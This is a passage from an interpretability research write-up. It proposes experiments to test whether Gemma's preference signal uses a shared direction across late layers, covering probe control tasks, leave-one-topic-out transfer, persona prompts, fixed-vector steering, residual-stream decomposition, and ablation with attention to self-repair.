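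Comparing the transfer scores of topic and value probes can mislead if one property is harder to read than the other. If topic probes scored only 0.32 at their own layers and 0.30 after transfer, they would keep 94% of their accuracy. Value probes that fell from 0.83 to 0.75 would keep 90%, despite their higher scores. Researchers should therefore compare each transferred probe with the probe trained at the layer where they apply it.

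### Control tasks for the probes

Topic probes might also pick up value. Gemma prefers mathematics to harmful requests, so a probe that separates the two could be using either their topic or how much Gemma favours them. Control tasks can help tell these two explanations apart.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word a random label and used the same label everywhere the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising individual words. Their linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. They call this 26-point difference the probe's selectivity. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker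 evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

For Gemma, researchers could give each of the 14 topics a random number and train probes to predict it. The probes could use only information about topic, and the numbers would not be systematically related to Gemma's preferences. With so few topics, a random set of numbers would often correlate with the topics' average utilities by chance (the standard deviation of that correlation is about 0.28), so researchers would have to average over many sets.

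Another control is to shuffle the real utilities among tasks on the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled utilities can learn little except each topic's average. If it transferred across the late block as well as the real probe does, much of the agreement between layers could come from topic. Mehrafarin and Konstas used this design to check that their probes detected more than each activation's position in a chain of reasoning. They shuffled labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in their main results beat the shuffled versions.

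Controls are particularly important when comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help the probe even if that layer represented parts of speech no better. Gemma's layer 2 probe may benefit in the same way.

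Random labels are an imperfect way to grade a probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A model's activations may already contain everything a random task requires, so a high score on random labels need not mean that the probe learned the task itself. This matters less for Gemma's grids, which are meant to measure how well information about topic transfers, not to decide which probe is best.

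### Test transfer on unseen topics

The published transfer grid appears to use topics from the probes' training data. Researchers could instead leave out each topic in turn, train a probe at each layer on the others, and apply every probe to the omitted topic at every layer. With 14 topics and 20 layers, this takes 280 regressions and no new runs of the model.

If layers share a direction for value, a probe trained at one layer should transfer to the others nearly as well on an unseen topic as on a familiar one. If the general signal is layer-specific, each probe should work on the new topic at its own layer but fail at the others. Since the probes already transfer well on familiar topics, this second result would suggest that late layers share descriptions of particular topics but encode the more general signal separately.

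Good transfer would not settle whether the signal is evaluative, because difficulty, length and tone also vary within topics. The topic labels are also imprecise. Gilg and colleagues used a language model to label the tasks, and its labels matched a second model's on 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks compared. The training data therefore probably still includes some tasks on the supposedly unseen topic, filed under other labels.

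A probe's correlation can be lower on a single topic even if its errors are no larger, because utilities may vary less within a topic. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across all tasks but 0.5 within a topic, and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The correlation is then 0.89 across all tasks and 0.71 within the topic. Researchers should therefore use the same tasks to compare transferred probes with those trained at the target layer.

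### Apply one direction after changing the preference

To separate value from description, researchers have to change a task's value while keeping the task the same. They could take the preference vector w from layer 32 and record activations for a task about cheese after "You adore cheese" and again after "You hate cheese". At each layer m they would compute

Δ(m) = w·x_adore(m) − w·x_hate(m)

Anything that contributes equally to both scores, such as the task's length, cancels out. If the late layers share an evaluative direction, Δ should follow the change in Gemma's choices at all of them. If the encoding is layer-specific, Δ should follow that change only near layer 32. A direction that describes only the task should give a Δ close to zero at every layer.

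The persona experiments come close to such a test, but Gilg and colleagues compared personas only within each of five layers. Testing each persona's probe on the other personas at the other four layers would give 840 new scores, from 42 ordered pairs of personas and 20 ordered pairs of layers. Those scores would show whether the signal that personas share has the same direction across layers.

The main risk is that w responds to a description of the prompt, such as "this task involves something hated". A prompt like "Your neighbour hates cheese" could help, because it mentions the same attitude but gives Gemma much less reason to avoid the task. If Gemma's choices barely changed but Δ moved as much as it did under "You hate cheese", w would be tracking the mention of hatred and not Gemma's preference. The biography experiments also include a version in which the edited sentence says that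 the character loves collecting vintage postcards, which shows how much an irrelevant edit moves the score.

The size of Δ is also evidence about maintenance. It should stay about the same if later layers don't change the signal, and grow if they strengthen it. But growth wouldn't prove that they strengthen the signal, because they might add other differences between the prompts, such as a warmer tone for the coming reply.

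### Steer every layer with the same vector

Gilg et al. and Jiang et al. both steered each layer with its own vector, so their results fit either a shared direction or a different one at each layer. Researchers could steer every layer with one fixed vector and compare the effect with that of each layer's own vector. If the direction is shared, the fixed vector should work about as well as the layer's own vector wherever steering works. If directions are layer-specific, the fixed vector should lose its effect at layers where the layer's own vector still controls the choice.

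Steering successfully with a vector at layers before the one it came from would be weak evidence of a shared direction, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Even if only layer 23 reads value along w, adding w at layer 10 could still change the choice if enough of it survived to layer 23. Adding the vector at layers after its source is therefore more informative. Steering early layers with a later layer's vector would still help explain why the early layers' own vectors have little effect. If layer 23's vector worked at layer 10 but layer 10's own vector did not, the problem would probably be the direction that the early probe found, not the depth of the intervention.

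In Gemma's late block, this test is useful only at layers 26 to 34, because interventions at later layers no longer change the choice. For layers 35 to 59, researchers would have to measure some other behaviour, such as the tone of the response.

Matching the random controls to the fixed vector in length is not enough, because activations can vary more along one direction than another. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the preference vector and 1 along a random direction, adding a vector of length 20 shifts them by two standard deviations along the preference vector but by 20 along the random one. Kocielnik and colleagues accounted for this by scaling each steering vector by the spread of the activations along it, and compared its effect with those of eight random directions per model. For Gemma, a second kind of control could be the difference between the activations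 for two tasks of equal utility. This vector would reflect natural variation in the activations but have little to do with value.

Even if a fixed vector steered Gemma's choices at all nine layers, it might represent a descriptive property of the task, such as difficulty, rather than its value. If Gemma's choices depend on how difficult a task seems, and the residual stream encodes difficulty along the same direction across those layers, adding that direction would also steer its choices.

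### Trace each layer's contribution to the score

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can split any change in the score exactly. For a fixed direction w,

w·x(m) = w·x(l) + Σ (w·aₖ + w·fₖ)

where aₖ and fₖ are what the attention and feed-forward steps of layer k add to the stream, and the sum runs from layer l to layer m − 1. Each term's covariance with utility shows how much that step adds to the value signal along w.

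In another invented example, the score's covariance with utility is 4 at both layer 26 and layer 40. In passive persistence, each step between them contributes roughly zero. In active maintenance, one step might contribute −3 by partly erasing the signal, and a later one +3 by rewriting it. A probe would give the same readings at layers 26 and 40 in both cases, so the transfer grid can't separate them. If the encoding is instead layer-specific and later layers clear out old directions, the contributions after layer 26 should add up to about −4.

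Measuring the contributions of attention and feed-forward steps separately helps identify the source of the value signal. At the end-of-turn token, a positive contribution from attention would suggest that the model is updating its estimate of the task's value from the task's tokens, while one from a feed-forward step would suggest that it is strengthening or transforming an existing signal.

Oskin broke down his 12-layer models in a similar way, using the direction of the model's final answer instead of value. Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from that direction at every layer. Feed-forward outputs stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network, then turned to about 55 degrees by the last layer. The feed-forward steps therefore wrote most of the answer.

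He warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to misread in high dimensions. In Gemma's residual stream, an output at 85 degrees to the preference vector would have a cosine of 0.087 with it, more than six times the typical value for a random direction. Many such outputs could add up to a substantial signal. Researchers would need to run the same analysis on random directions with similar variance before treating any contribution as meaningful.

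A step that writes something correlated with utility, such as topic, could also seem to maintain value. Splitting Δ, the difference between the "adore" and "hate" prompts, would avoid most of this problem because the task is the same in both runs. Even then, finding that a step contributes along w would not show that any later step uses that contribution.

### Remove value at one layer and look for its return

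An intervention could test maintenance more directly. Researchers would remove several directions that carry value, possibly including the preference vectors for all seven personas, at one layer in the late block, such as layer 28. They would first check that newly trained probes at that layer could no longer predict utility. After that, they would test whether the original probe and newly trained ones could predict it at later layers.

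If the signal was only persisting from earlier layers, it should stay absent. If later layers maintain it, the original probe should work again. If each layer uses a different direction, value might return in a form that only the fresh probes can detect. Removing the directions first at the end-of-turn token alone, and then at every token, would help show whether the returning signal comes from value stored at the tasks' tokens or the model recomputes it from the tasks' descriptions.

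Gilg and colleagues removed only one direction at a time. Other studies have removed a direction at every layer so that later layers could not rewrite it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in an 80-layer model with a direction associated with derailed responses. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This shows that the behaviour depended on the direction, but because the study removed it at every layer, the results don't show whether later layers would have rewritten it.

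Kocielnik and colleagues also removed directions for risk-taking at every layer, and compared this with removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. In one check on questionnaire answers, removing the random subspaces left 99% of the steering effect. An experiment on Gemma would need a stricter control, because removing random directions changed its choices more than removing the preference vector did. The random subspaces should therefore match the amount of activation removed as well as the number of dimensions.

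### Self-repair after ablation

Models often seem to compensate when researchers remove part of a computation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another could make up for some of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 counts as self-repair. They found self-repair in many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next.

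Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the rescaling step divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. In Gemma, the remaining value signal could grow in the same way even if no layer restored what the researchers removed. Measuring the stream before rescaling would avoid the most direct form of this error, although later layers would still receive enlarged inputs.

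In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent repair can come from components that were already opposing the signal. In Rushing and Nanda's example, another component might have been subtracting 0.3 and stopped once the head's signal was gone. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, including Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed that signal in proportion to its strength. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far less than the earlier estimate, but they studied only this one task.

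Removing a value signal at one layer can reduce the later signal by less than expected even when later layers restore none of it. Suppose layer 28 supplies a signal v, and layer 40 subtracts 30% of whatever signal it receives, which leaves 0.7v. If researchers remove v, layer 40 has nothing to subtract, and the later signal is zero. The later signal has fallen by 0.7v instead of v, which looks like partial repair, but the later layers no longer distinguish favoured tasks from others. Researchers should therefore check whether scores at later layers still correlate with utility, not only whether the total change is smaller than expected.

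The experiments should also vary how much of the signal they remove. Ahmad and colleagues set their main neurons' signal to several strengths between its normal value and its reverse. Straight lines fitted to the effects at three strengths predicted the effects at strengths in between fairly well, so these components did not switch on only when the signal disappeared. In Gemma, halving the value signal before removing it completely could show whether later layers respond in proportion to the loss or only when the loss is large.

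If an experiment only partly removes value, later layers can appear to restore it. A linear probe might fail at layer 28 even though value remains in a form that the model's nonlinear steps can use, and layer 29 might then convert it back into a linear form. Removing too much can hide real restoration, because it may also erase the information about the task that Gemma needs to evaluate it.

### Comparing the predictions

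| Experiment | One shared direction for value | A different direction at each layer | Descriptive features only | Separates persistence from maintenance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer grids for other properties | Value transfers at least as well as most properties | Value transfers worse than most properties | Value transfers about as well as the features that predict it | No |
| Transfer on unseen topics | Stays high throughout the late block | Falls at layers other than the probe's own | Stays high only if the features apply across topics | No |
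| One direction after a prompt changes value | Score follows the change at every late layer | Score follows the change only near the direction's own layer | Score stays the same, unless it responds to a feature of the prompt | Partly, from the size of the change |
| Steering with one fixed vector | Works about as well as each later layer's own vector | Fails at later layers where their own vectors work | Can work if choices depend on the features | No |
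| Contributions of attention and feed-forward steps | Value stays readable along the fixed direction | Later layers remove value from the fixed direction | Contributions follow the task's properties, not changes in preference | Yes |
| Removing a value subspace | If value returns, the original probe can read it | If value returns, only new probes can read it | The features may or may not return | Yes, if the removal is complete |

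The prompt experiment separates evaluative from descriptive content most clearly, especially with the "neighbour" control. Testing on unseen topics rules out topic-specific features but not broader ones. The contribution and removal experiments can separate evaluative from descriptive content only if researchers also vary the model's preferences.

It makes sense to start with unseen topics and the grids for other properties, because both need only activations from ordinary runs. If value probes stopped transferring between layers on unseen topics, there would be little reason to ask whether later layers maintain a shared direction. If they kept transferring while probes for topic and length failed, researchers would have a specific effect to investigate with the more demanding interventions.
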